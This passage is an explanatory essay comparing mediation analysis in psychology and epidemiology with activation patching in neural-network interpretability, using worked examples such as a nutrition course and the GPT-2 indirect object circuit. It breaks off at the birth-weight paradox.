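# What neural-network interpretability can learn from the record of mediation analysis in psychology and epidemiology

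## How mediation analysis works, and how it came to be used on neural networks

Mediation analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. Psychologists and epidemiologists have used it for decades, usually to learn why a therapy, school programme or exposure has the effect it does. More recently, it has been adopted by researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Their intermediate variable is a piece of the network. Unlike a psychologist studying a person's state of mind, they can set that variable to a chosen value, leave the rest of the network alone, and run it again.

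An everyday example is a nutrition course for people at risk of heart disease, similar to one mentioned in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* (Schuler, Coffman and colleagues, 2024). The course is the *treatment* (A), the cause whose effect is under study. The participants' heart health is the *outcome* (Y). Diet is the *mediator* (M), because the course changes what people eat, which in turn affects their hearts. Some of the benefit may bypass diet, for instance if participants start walking to the class. The part of the effect that runs through the mediator is the *indirect effect*, and the rest is the *direct effect*. Separating the two effects is useful to a clinic, which could drop much of the syllabus if most of the benefit came through diet.

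Diet would instead be a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome, if people's eating habits had affected both whether they signed up and how healthy they were. It would be a moderator if the course worked better for people who already ate well. As Schuler and colleagues stress, researchers generally cannot distinguish these roles statistically, so they have to assign them beforehand from knowledge of the subject.

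### The Baron and Kenny procedure

In 1986, the social psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny gave the field its standard procedure, which uses three linear regressions. A regression coefficient is the average change in one variable associated with a one-unit change in another, holding any other variables in the equation fixed.

- Y = i₁ + cA + e₁ gives c, the total effect of the treatment.
- M = i₂ + aA + e₂ gives a, the effect of the treatment on the mediator.
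- Y = i₃ + c′A + bM + e₃ gives b, the effect of the mediator, and c′, the direct effect.

The i terms are intercepts, and the e terms are whatever the line does not fit. In the course example, A is 1 for people who took the course and 0 for people who did not, M is portions of vegetables a day, and Y is a heart health score out of 100. Suppose the regressions give a = 2, b = 3.25, c = 12 and c′ = 5.5. The course adds two portions a day, and each portion is associated with 3.25 more points, so the indirect effect is ab = 6.5 points. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the same result, c − c′ = 12 − 5.5 = 6.5.

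The agreement follows from the algebra. Substituting the equation for M into the equation that contains both A and M gives A a coefficient of c′ + ab. That coefficient is c in the regression of Y on A alone, so c = c′ + ab, or ab = c − c′. The identity is exact for ordinary least-squares regressions on the same people. It can fail when some participants lack one of the measurements, and it does not in general hold for yes-or-no outcomes and the non-linear models used with them.

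Baron and Kenny also used a sequence of significance tests to decide whether there was mediation. The researcher first checks that c differs from zero, so that there is an effect to explain, and then that a does, because a treatment cannot work through a mediator it does not change. In the regression with both variables, b must be significant and c′ must be smaller than c. Researchers called the mediation "full" if c′ fell to zero and "partial" otherwise. Methodologists have since dropped the requirement that c be significant, because a treatment can have two indirect effects that cancel out. For example, more intelligent assembly-line workers may spot more faults but also get bored sooner, so intelligence can look unrelated to the number of errors even though it affects them through both paths.

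None of these tests bears on the product ab itself. The Sobel test, which Michael Sobel had published in 1982, does. It divides ab by an estimate of its standard error:

z = ab / √(b²s_a² + a²s_b²)

Here s_a and s_b are the standard errors of the two slopes. If s_a is 0.5 and s_b is 1 in the nutrition study, the denominator is about 2.58 and z is about 2.5, above the usual threshold of 1.96. The test assumes that ab follows a bell curve, but the product of two noisy estimates does so only in large samples, and in small samples the test misses real effects. Many researchers now prefer the bootstrap. They redraw the participants at random with replacement thousands of times, recompute ab for each draw, and check whether the middle 95 per cent of the results includes zero.

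Anyone with regression software could use the method, and many people did. Schuler and colleagues report nearly 125,000 citations of the 1986 article. The method spread from social psychology to health research, where investigators use it to find out how behavioural programmes work, and the US National Institute of Mental Health now encourages such analyses. Epidemiologists, who often study exposures that nobody could assign at random, approached the same problem with different concerns, above all what "indirect effect" means when the equations are not linear.

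### Effects as differences between outcomes

Baron and Kenny defined the indirect effect as the product ab within a particular set of equations, so with different equations there may be no single product to compute. James Robins and Sander Greenland in 1992, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl in 2001, defined the effects without equations, as differences between the outcomes that the same person would have under different conditions. Schuler and colleagues think the main gain is that researchers first define the effect, then ask which assumptions would allow it to be estimated from data, and only then choose an estimation method.

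Here *a* stands for taking the course and *a′* for not taking it. This *a* is unrelated to the slope in the regressions. Y(a) is the health score a person would have with the course, and Y(a′) is the score they would have without it. M(a) and M(a′) are the diets the person would have in each case. The definitions also require Y(a, M(a′)), the score a person would have if they took the course but ate as they would have without it. Statisticians call this a cross-world counterfactual because it combines the treatment from one possible world with the mediator from another. The reverse is Y(a′, M(a)), the score a person would have if they skipped the course but ate as they would have with it.

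Suppose the average scores are 62 for Y(a), 50 for Y(a′), 54 for Y(a, M(a′)) and 55 for Y(a′, M(a)). These scores give the following effects.

| Effect | Definition | Nutrition course |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect (TE) | Y(a) − Y(a′) | 62 − 50 = 12 |
| Natural indirect effect (NIE) | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | 62 − 54 = 8 |
| Pure indirect effect (PIE) | Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′) | 55 − 50 = 5 |
| Pure direct effect | Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′) | 54 − 50 = 4 |
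| Total direct effect | Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) | 62 − 55 = 7 |

The total effect can be split into the NIE and the pure direct effect (8 + 4) or into the PIE and the total direct effect (5 + 7). The NIE is three points larger than the PIE because, in this example, a better diet does more for people who also get whatever else the course provides. This difference is the interaction (INT). Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity in the PIE row, but *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) follows the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who reserves the term for the quantity in the NIE row.

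The regressions gave 6.5 points because Baron and Kenny's equation fits a single slope to both groups. Two extra portions of vegetables add 8 points for people on the course and 5 for everyone else, or 4 and 2.5 points a portion. If the two groups are equally large, their diets are equally varied, and nothing else influences both diet and health, least squares returns the midpoint, 3.25 points a portion. Two portions then add 6.5 points, which is halfway between the NIE and the PIE.

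Researchers cannot observe Y(a, M(a′)) directly in any study of people. Each participant either took the course or did not, and researchers see only the diet and score that went with that condition. They have to estimate the missing outcomes from other participants, and the accuracy of those estimates depends on whether their assumptions about what else differs between the participants are right.

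### What a transformer is made of

A language model is a program that takes in a text and scores every possible next word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers still use heavily, has 768 numbers in each list.

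The text then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small, and each layer revises the lists. Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, or 144 in total, and the heads in a layer operate in parallel. For every token, a head computes how much weight to put on that token and on each token before it, then blends their information in those proportions. In "The keys to the cabinet", for example, a head might bring the fact that "keys" is plural forward to the end of the phrase, where a verb is likely to come next. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a smaller network that processes each token's list on its own.

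Each head and MLP adds its output to the lists rather than overwriting them. Interpretability researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the total at the last token into a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

Training fixes a network's weights, which determine how each part transforms its input. Activations are the numbers those parts produce on a particular text. When an interpretability researcher calls a head a mediator, the mediating variable is the head's activation, which depends on the input and affects the output.

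The nutrition researcher had to assume a causal order, but in a neural network the wiring determines it. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a network's computation graph is, by definition, the full causal graph from input to output. Nobody has to guess whether a head in layer five comes before a head in layer nine. But the graph is far too large to read, so researchers look for the few nodes that matter to a given behaviour.

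If a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at one layer, at every token, with its values from another text, the network produces the output for that other text, because everything later in the network depends on the stream. This swap reproduces the total effect but doesn't help locate where in the network it arises. A single head is a more informative mediator because the stream carries other information around it. That path around the head corresponds to walking to class in the nutrition example.

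### Activation patching, run by run

Activation patching measures the quantities defined above. Mueller and colleagues illustrate it with subject–verb agreement. After "The key" a model should favour "is", and after "The keys" it should favour "are". The aim is to find which attention heads carry the noun's number. The treatment is the change of prompt, with "The keys" as *a′* and "The key" as *a*. The outcome can be the logit difference, the score for "is" minus the score for "are". The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

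In the clean run, the researcher feeds in "The key" and stores the activation of every head. Suppose the logit difference, Y(a), is 3.0.

In the corrupted run, the researcher feeds in "The keys" and again stores everything. The logit difference, Y(a′), might be −2.0. The total effect of changing the prompt is therefore 5.0.

In the patched run, the researcher feeds in "The key" again but replaces the activation of the head under study with its activation from the corrupted run. The patch doesn't affect earlier layers or the other heads in the same layer, but later layers compute from a slightly different residual stream. If the logit difference falls to 1.8, that value is Y(a, M(a′)), and the head's NIE is 3.0 − 1.8 = 1.2.

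Putting a corrupted activation into a clean run in this way is called *noising*. In *denoising*, the researcher does the reverse, feeding in "The keys" and giving the head its activation from "The key". If the logit difference then rises from −2.0 to −1.2, the PIE is 0.8. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, noising is the default way to measure the importance of components in transformers. They also list other names for the operation, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

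In a neural network, a researcher can compute the cross-world outcome, which no study of people can observe, with one more run of the program. The researcher then has all four outcomes for the same pair of prompts and doesn't need regression to estimate the missing ones. Patching a clean activation into the clean run also tests the code, because any change in the output means there is a bug. To rank all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by noising, the researcher makes 144 patched runs for each pair of prompts and averages the results over many pairs.

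### How patching spread, and present practice

Before patching became common, interpretability researchers relied on probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the text, such as whether the subject is plural, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, so Mueller and colleagues warn that probes can return many false positives. In scattered work from 2017 onwards, researchers began to intervene on models by forcing individual neurons on or off, or by shifting activations in the direction a probe suggested.

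*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced mediation analysis as an explicit framework for interpreting neural networks. It studied gender bias in transformer language models, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators and using three datasets that test a model's sensitivity to grammatical gender. Vaidvanathan and colleagues describe one of these datasets as changing a single pronoun in the prompt, "she" for "he". Vig and colleagues found that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network and that some components amplified or suppressed one another's effects. They could also separate the input's direct effect from its effect through the mediators. The design answers a narrow question precisely, because a pronoun swap exposes only the components that respond to it, and Mueller and colleagues note that the results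 are hard to generalise to every kind of gendered word. Other researchers mainly adopted the paper's method, which scores each component in the same way throughout the model.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) applied a version of the idea, called causal tracing, to factual recall. The prompts were incomplete statements of fact, such as one that names a landmark and stops just before the city. Instead of using a second meaningful prompt, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, which damaged the model's answer. They then restored clean activations one location at a time to find which locations brought the answer back, a form of denoising with noise used in place of a corrupted prompt.

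The tracing pointed to MLPs in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that the model stores facts there, and they tested the claim by changing the weights at various layers and tokens to replace one fact with another. Edits worked best in the middle layers at the last subject token, which matched the tracing and supported the claim. Later work has weakened that support. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hase and others in which the traced location was not always the best place to edit.

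By the time Mueller and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, researchers typically used the indirect effect to decide whether a component matters to a task. The survey's general formula compares a metric on an ordinary run with the same metric after the researcher sets one mediator to another value. The result is the NIE when that value comes from a corrupted prompt. The survey sorts studies by their choice of mediator. Whole layers are easy to search because there are few of them, but studying them reveals little about how a model works. Neurons and heads are more precise, but a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also use *directions*, weighted combinations of many neurons, which tend to be easier to interpret. However, directions have to be learned with additional tools, which may pick up patterns the original model does not use.

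Computing limits also affect which methods researchers use. Testing components one at a time takes one run per component, but testing every possible set of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would take 2¹⁴⁴ runs, a number with 44 digits. Researchers therefore use greedy searches, which add the most promising component at each step, or approximations such as attribution patching. Attribution patching computes the slope of the outcome with respect to every activation in a single backward pass, then multiplies each slope by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations to estimate all the indirect effects at once. The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the outcome changes linearly between the two activation values, and Mueller and colleagues do not count the method as strictly causal.

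Researchers often use patching scores to help find a *circuit*, a subset of the components that they claim is responsible for a behaviour. The best-known example is the circuit of 26 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2023. Its task uses sentences in which two people go to a shop and one hands something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when they ablate every component outside the circuit, replacing its activation with zero, an average or a value from another input. Mueller and colleagues find little agreement on evaluation beyond this. Most studies devise their own methods, which makes results hard to compare. They also say that the choice of replacement value strongly affects which components a study picks out, but they discuss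 it only in an appendix because their subject is the choice of mediator.

Interpretability researchers adopted mediation analysis after psychologists and epidemiologists had already found many problems with its use on people. Critics objected that an unmeasured variable could influence both the mediator and the outcome, making the two move together without one causing the other. They also warned of post-treatment bias, which arises when researchers select participants by, or statistically adjust for, something the treatment has changed. Finally, they complained that authors claimed to know how a treatment worked when their data showed only that part of its effect was associated with a change in one measured variable.

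## Choosing which effect to measure

Before researchers can estimate how much of an effect runs through a mediator, they have to define the quantity they want to estimate, called the *estimand*. In psychology and epidemiology, many researchers chose a procedure without first doing this. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a scoping review with a focus on California, covers nine studies that used mediation analysis. Three research teams subtracted one regression coefficient from another, four multiplied coefficients, and two used a method that economists had applied to the pay gap between men and women. None of the teams clearly stated whether they were splitting a gap into parts or estimating a causal effect, and only four discussed their assumptions.

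The same diagram, with arrows from treatment to mediator to outcome, can represent quite different questions. Raudenbush and Hong (2017), in *Three Mediation Stories, Three Analytic Strategies*, give three examples that psychologists would usually analyse with the same regressions. The first is whether bedtime reading accounts for the link between parents' education and children's reading. Nobody in that study proposes to change the parents' education, so only the bedtime reading needs a causal interpretation. The second is whether lower exposure to violence explains the effect of moving to an affluent neighbourhood on mothers' depression. Here both the move and the exposure are causes, and the harm from exposure may depend on whether the family moved. The third is whether cognitive skill explains the effect of college on earnings. Nobody can assign a person a level of skill, so Raudenbush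 and Hong suggest looking at people whose skill college would not change. If college still raises their earnings a lot, skill can't be the whole explanation.

An interpretability researcher can assign a head any activation, which removes the obstacle in the college example, but they still have to choose which effect to measure. In the subject–verb example, noising a head gave an effect of 1.2 and denoising it gave 0.8. Both are exact. The first is how much the model loses when only that head stops carrying information from the clean prompt, and the second is how much it gains when only that head starts carrying it.

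Setting the head's contribution to zero gives a third number. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised network whose output is the sum of its components' contributions. Suppose a component contributes 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one. Patching the clean value into the corrupted run changes the output by 1, whereas deleting the component from that run changes it by 4. If the contributions were 4 and 0, patching would change the output by 4 and deletion would do nothing. Neither effect limits the size of the other, so a researcher who reports that a head "matters" has to say which intervention they used. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of components that recovers much of the model's performance under a specified intervention and evaluation procedure.

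### Whether there has to be a total effect

Baron and Kenny's procedure began with a test of the total effect. Zhao, Lynch and Chen (2010), in *Reconsidering Baron and Kenny*, describe supervisors who told their students to find the effect before looking for mediators, and students who abandoned the project when they didn't find one. Zhao and colleagues object that paths with opposite signs can cancel, as in the example of the assembly-line workers.

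One of Zhao and colleagues' examples is the availability of condoms. If condoms make sex with several partners seem less risky, people may have more of it, which spreads infections. Condoms also block infections directly. Suppose the change in behaviour causes 3 extra infections per thousand people and the physical protection prevents 3. The total effect is zero, but a health department would want to know about both paths. Zhao and colleagues call this *competitive mediation*, as opposed to *complementary mediation*, in which the indirect and direct effects have the same sign. They think the two are equally likely beforehand and equally interesting, and that a researcher only has to show that the indirect effect differs from zero to establish mediation.

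Methodologists in psychology had made similar points for years, but applied researchers rarely acted on them. Zhao and colleagues found that, up to April 2009, 240 articles in three leading journals of marketing and consumer research had cited Baron and Kenny, while five had cited any of the dissenting papers or Kenny's own later revisions.

Cancellation can also occur within a single case. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder has no total effect on survival, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. But a hiker who faced the boulder without ducking would have died, so with survival as 1 and death as 0, the natural indirect effect through ducking is 1 − 0 = 1.

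The old requirement does suit questions that assume an effect. A clinic that asks why its nutrition course works has assumed that it works, and should check that it does. Asking whether the course changes health through diet doesn't require that assumption.

In networks, opposing paths are easy to find. The GPT-2 small circuit for indirect object identification, the task of naming the person who receives something, includes two "negative name mover" heads that push the model towards the wrong name. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the stronger of these heads, the logit difference rose by about 1.25. A researcher who studied only prompt pairs with a large total effect would still notice this head, because the heads that favour the right name outweigh it. On a pair where the opposing heads balanced, the researcher might conclude that the model had ignored the change of prompt. They can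 rule this out without a regression by patching the components anyway and keeping the sign of each effect, so that helpful and harmful components don't cancel in a summary.

Opposing paths also make the *proportion mediated*, the indirect effect divided by the total effect, hard to interpret. Suppose condoms still cause 3 extra infections through behaviour but prevent 10. The total effect is −7, and the proportion mediated by behaviour is −43 per cent. If they prevent only 2, the total is +1 and the proportion is 300 per cent, although the behavioural path is the same. The proportion also depends on the choice of indirect effect. In the nutrition example, the NIE is 67 per cent of the total and the PIE is 42 per cent, so the percentage means little unless the researcher says which indirect effect was used. With data from people, the ratio also becomes very unstable as the total approaches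 zero, so methodologists advise against computing it when the total is small.

Interpretability researchers often use the same ratio under the name *recovery*. They rescale a denoising result so that the corrupted run scores 0 and the clean run scores 1, which is the same as dividing the PIE by the total effect. In a network whose components' effects add, one component can score above 1 only if the combined effect of the others has the opposite sign.

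In real networks, the effects of components don't simply add, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they ablated groups of heads. Replacing the activations of all 26 heads in the indirect object circuit with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Doing the same to all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68, so the circuit appears to account for 129 per cent of the heads' total effect. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, ablating every head lowered the logit difference less than ablating the circuit alone. This happens because ablating the other 118 heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated.

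### When the mediator's effect depends on everything else

Baron and Kenny's regressions assume that treatment and mediator do not interact, since they fit a single slope to both groups. This assumption is easy to test by adding the product of treatment and mediator to the regression. But in *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, Rijnhart, Lamp and colleagues (2021) reviewed 175 papers published between 2015 and 2019 and found that only about 10 per cent reported such a test. An undetected interaction can hide even the direction of an effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite an epidemiological study of *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in which alcohol appeared to raise the risk of infection among younger people and lower it among older ones.

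The four outcomes from the previous section are enough to define interaction without any regression:

INT = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

This is the change in the outcome when treatment and mediator both switch, minus the changes from switching each one alone. Those two changes are the pure direct effect (PDE) and the PIE. Adding the three quantities gives

PIE + PDE + INT = [Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)] + [Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′)] + [Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)]

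Both cross-world terms cancel, as do two of the three copies of Y(a′), and what remains is Y(a) − Y(a′). Therefore

TE = PIE + PDE + INT

In the nutrition example, the decomposition is 12 = 5 + 4 + 3. The NIE includes the last 3 points as part of diet's effect (NIE = PIE + INT). A researcher could equally assign them to the direct effect, and no data can determine which is right, because people gain those points only from the combination.

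Two small networks show how far the NIE and PIE can diverge. Let M be a head's activation and B everything that reaches the output by other routes. Both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt.

| Outcome | Y(a) | Y(a′) | Y(a, M(a′)) | Y(a′, M(a)) | NIE | PIE | PDE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = M + B | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Y = max(M, B) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
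| Y = M × B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the contributions of M and B add, the choice of estimand makes no difference. When either is enough on its own, as with the maximum, denoising M restores the answer completely, but noising M does nothing because B still supplies the answer. A researcher who only noises will therefore discard M. When the output needs both, as with the product, noising M destroys the answer, but denoising M does nothing because B is still corrupted. The percentages attributed to M and B can also sum to 200, since noising attributes 100 per cent of the product's total effect to each of them, and denoising does the same for the maximum.

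A transformer generally has some interaction, because later layers combine a head's output with the information that travels around it, partly through non-additive operations such as the softmax that turns attention scores into weights. Vig and colleagues assumed no interaction in their study of gender bias after finding that the NIE and PIE nearly agreed. That assumption was reasonable for their prompts, which differed by one pronoun, because interaction shrinks as the two prompts' activations get closer, but it is a poor default for other tasks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every head by its NIE and by its PIE on indirect object identification in GPT-2 medium, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15.

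### The indirect object circuit, head by head

The most detailed measurements come from GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand what each of the circuit's 26 heads does. The correct next word after "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Nine heads in the early and middle layers, which Wang and colleagues call duplicate token, previous token and induction heads, detect that "John" has appeared twice and where. Four S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Three name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the output. Eight backup name movers can replace them, and two negative name movers work against them.

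Vaidyanathan and colleagues generated 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used three different names, so no name was repeated. For every head they computed the NIE, the PIE and the interaction, all in units of logit difference. In the usual notation, L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
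| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 behaves like the maximum in the toy example. Its clean activation restores 2.575 logits to a corrupted run, more than any other head, but corrupting it in a clean run removes only 0.294, because the rest of the model can do most of its work without it. L9H6 ranks second by PIE, yet the model does slightly better on clean prompts when L9H6's activation comes from the corrupted prompt. L8H6 behaves like the product. It looks useless under denoising because its signal to avoid the repeated name doesn't help when the heads that receive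 it are working from a prompt with different names.

Each ranking therefore misses a recognisable group of heads. The four backup heads that resemble name movers rank 4–12 by PIE but 15–128 by NIE. All nine heads that detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. Noising is the usual method, so a typical study is more likely to miss backup heads than detectors.

Running both interventions takes little compute. All heads share the clean and corrupted runs, so testing all 144 takes 290 runs per prompt pair, compared with 146 for noising alone. Mueller recommended running both in 2024, suggesting that researchers keep a component if ablating it harms the behaviour or activating it produces the behaviour. The indirect object data allow a rough test of his rule. The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the 26 circuit heads, the top 26 by PIE include 14, and the two lists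 together include 23. The three they miss are the harmful heads at the bottom of both rankings, which a researcher would also find by looking for large negative effects. But the combined list also contains between 12 and 19 heads that are not in the circuit.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interaction rather than try to eliminate it, a view they take from epidemiology, where some researchers study interactions for their own sake. They treat a large interaction as a warning that a head's score depends on the prompt, and the interaction's sign as a clue to the head's role. A strongly negative value suggests that other heads can replace the head, and a positive value with a PIE near zero suggests that it needs other heads to be working.

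The sign of a head's interaction suggests its role but doesn't establish it. L10H7 has positive interaction, like the induction heads, but it harms the answer. Negative interaction doesn't reveal which heads are the substitutes either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers, the effects of three of the four backups that resemble name movers barely changed, although one would expect these backups to matter more without the name movers. L10H2 changed most clearly from having little effect to being useful. Its NIE rose from 0.05 to 0.31, though its own interaction is only −0.07.

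Noising and denoising can both miss the same component. Suppose Y = max(M × C, B), where M, C and B all go from 0 to 1 between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Noising M changes nothing because B keeps Y at 1, and denoising M changes nothing because C is still 0. NIE, PIE and INT are therefore all zero, although M and C together can produce the whole output. Finding them requires patching M and C together or ablating B first.

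### Causes that stand in for one another

Philosophers named this difficulty long before researchers began patching networks. They call an effect *overdetermined* when it has several causes, each sufficient to produce it. In an example that Mueller takes from Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would still have broken without either one of the rocks, so removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither rock broke it. In a related case, *preemption*, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's rock, which would otherwise have broken it, passes through the space where it was.

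When Mueller applied these ideas to interpretability in 2024, he had examples of preemption, including the backup name movers, which Wang and colleagues had found only by ablating groups of heads together. He conceded that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he thought that networks would more often have several causes whose effects add up, each with some measurable effect of its own.

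Evidence since then has mostly concerned partial overlap. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the logit difference by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. Single ablations don't miss either MLP, which was the failure Mueller expected, but adding their separate scores understates their combined effect.

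Backup heads can be harder to detect. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated the three name movers together in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant head by any score that measures one head at a time in the intact model, because both can have the same activation, the same slope and an ablation effect of zero.

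Their remedy is to ablate a known group of heads and measure how much the effect of every other head grows. This ranked a true backup above a head that was not a backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best score from the intact model and 50 per cent by chance. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only about 40 per cent, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not to damage in general. The method is limited because the researcher has to supply the first group of heads. Gong and colleagues remove a head's contribution altogether, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace its activation with one from a corrupted prompt, so the two teams may disagree about individual backups without either being wrong.

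Some behaviours do not seem to have a backup mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for the distinction between living and non-living things in four models. The researchers deleted the smallest circuit that reached 85 per cent faithfulness in each model, ran the same search on what was left, and found almost nothing. They note that a backup could exist if it were spread over many components or worked only on other kinds of text. Repeating the search after deleting the circuit is still a useful check, because a second good circuit would be direct evidence that the first was not the only explanation.

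### Multiplying averages along a chain

The product ab contains another assumption, which would be a problem even with no interaction at all. Both a and b are averages over people. The average indirect effect is the average of each person's own product, and that equals the product of the averages only if the two effects are uncorrelated across people:

average of (a × b) = (average a) × (average b) + covariance of a and b

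Suppose the nutrition course gets half the participants to eat two more portions of vegetables a day, but their hearts don't respond to vegetables. The other half would gain 2 points per portion but don't change their diet. The pairs (a, b) are (2, 0) and (0, 2). Each average is 1, so their product is 1, but the change in diet hasn't improved anyone's heart health. The true average effect through diet is 0, which is the product of the averages plus the covariance of −1. With pairs of (3, −1) and (−1, 3), both averages are still 1, but the change in diet makes every participant 3 points worse off.

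Random assignment doesn't help, because the averages in the example are already correct. The political scientist Adam Glynn points out in *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects* that regressions can estimate each link without bias and still give an indirect effect of the wrong sign, or show no effect where one exists. He suggests estimating the links separately within subgroups, adding interaction terms, and limiting the claim to people for whom the assumptions are plausible. Researchers can't do much more, because they never observe both a and b for the same person.

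An interpretability researcher can avoid the multiplication. Each prompt pair corresponds to one participant, and a patched run measures how the change in the head for that pair affects the output. The researcher then averages these effects, so the average is correct however much they vary across pairs.

The average can still be a poor description of individual prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads in the indirect object circuit, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the PIE across prompt pairs was larger than the average. The backup head L10H6 has an average PIE of 0.309, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±0.040, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.65. The 1,000 pairs are enough to estimate the average precisely, but on many individual pairs the head probably does nothing useful or makes the result worse.

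The problem can return in circuits, depending on how researchers join the links. As *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains, one standard algorithm works backwards from the output and removes each connection, or edge, whose ablation barely changes the result. Another approach ranks edges by their attribution patching scores. Both score an edge by its effect on the final output, so neither multiplies averages. But people read the resulting diagram as a set of routes, even though neither method measures the effect of each route.

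Suppose that on half the prompts head A influences head B, which affects the answer through head C. On the other half, A doesn't influence B, and B affects the answer through head D. The edges from A to B and from B to D both have real average effects, so the search keeps them. The diagram then shows a route from A through B to D that the model doesn't use on any prompt.

The risk is greater when researchers score each link by its effect on the next component. Mueller did this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that continues lists such as "1, 2, 3,". An earlier circuit included a component that promoted the next item in a sequence, but the circuit didn't show how the model computed that item. Mueller therefore made that component's activation the outcome and searched again. He found a plausible chain from detectors of individual numbers to detectors of number lists and then to detectors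 of increasing sequences. This explains where the component gets its information, but not how much the final answer depends on any of the early detectors. Mueller recommends treating each edge as a local relationship and drawing no conclusion about components further apart, unless one can affect the other only through the components between them.

Researchers can test a route directly with path patching, which changes only the part of a component's input that arrives along a chosen path. To test the route from A through B to D, they would corrupt A's contribution to B, pass the resulting change in B only to D, and record the change in the answer. If they do this for each prompt pair before averaging, the imaginary route above scores zero on every pair.

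## Choosing the prompts: post-treatment bias and unclear treatments

An average over prompt pairs depends on which pairs the researcher keeps. Researchers who study people similarly choose whom to analyse, often after the treatment has started to take effect. If the treatment influences who ends up in the analysis, the treated and untreated groups are no longer comparable, even if people were assigned to them at random. This error is called *post-treatment bias*.

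### The birth-weight paradox

Babies of mothers who smoke weigh less on average and die more often. About six decades ago, Jacob Yerushalmy noticed that among low-birth-weight babies, those of smokers died less often than those of non-smokers, and smoking looked harmful again only above about 3,000 grams (*Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*). Among low-birth-weight American babies born in 1991, the death rate for smokers' babies was 0.79 times the rate for non-smokers' babies (*The birth weight "paradox" uncovered?*, 2006).

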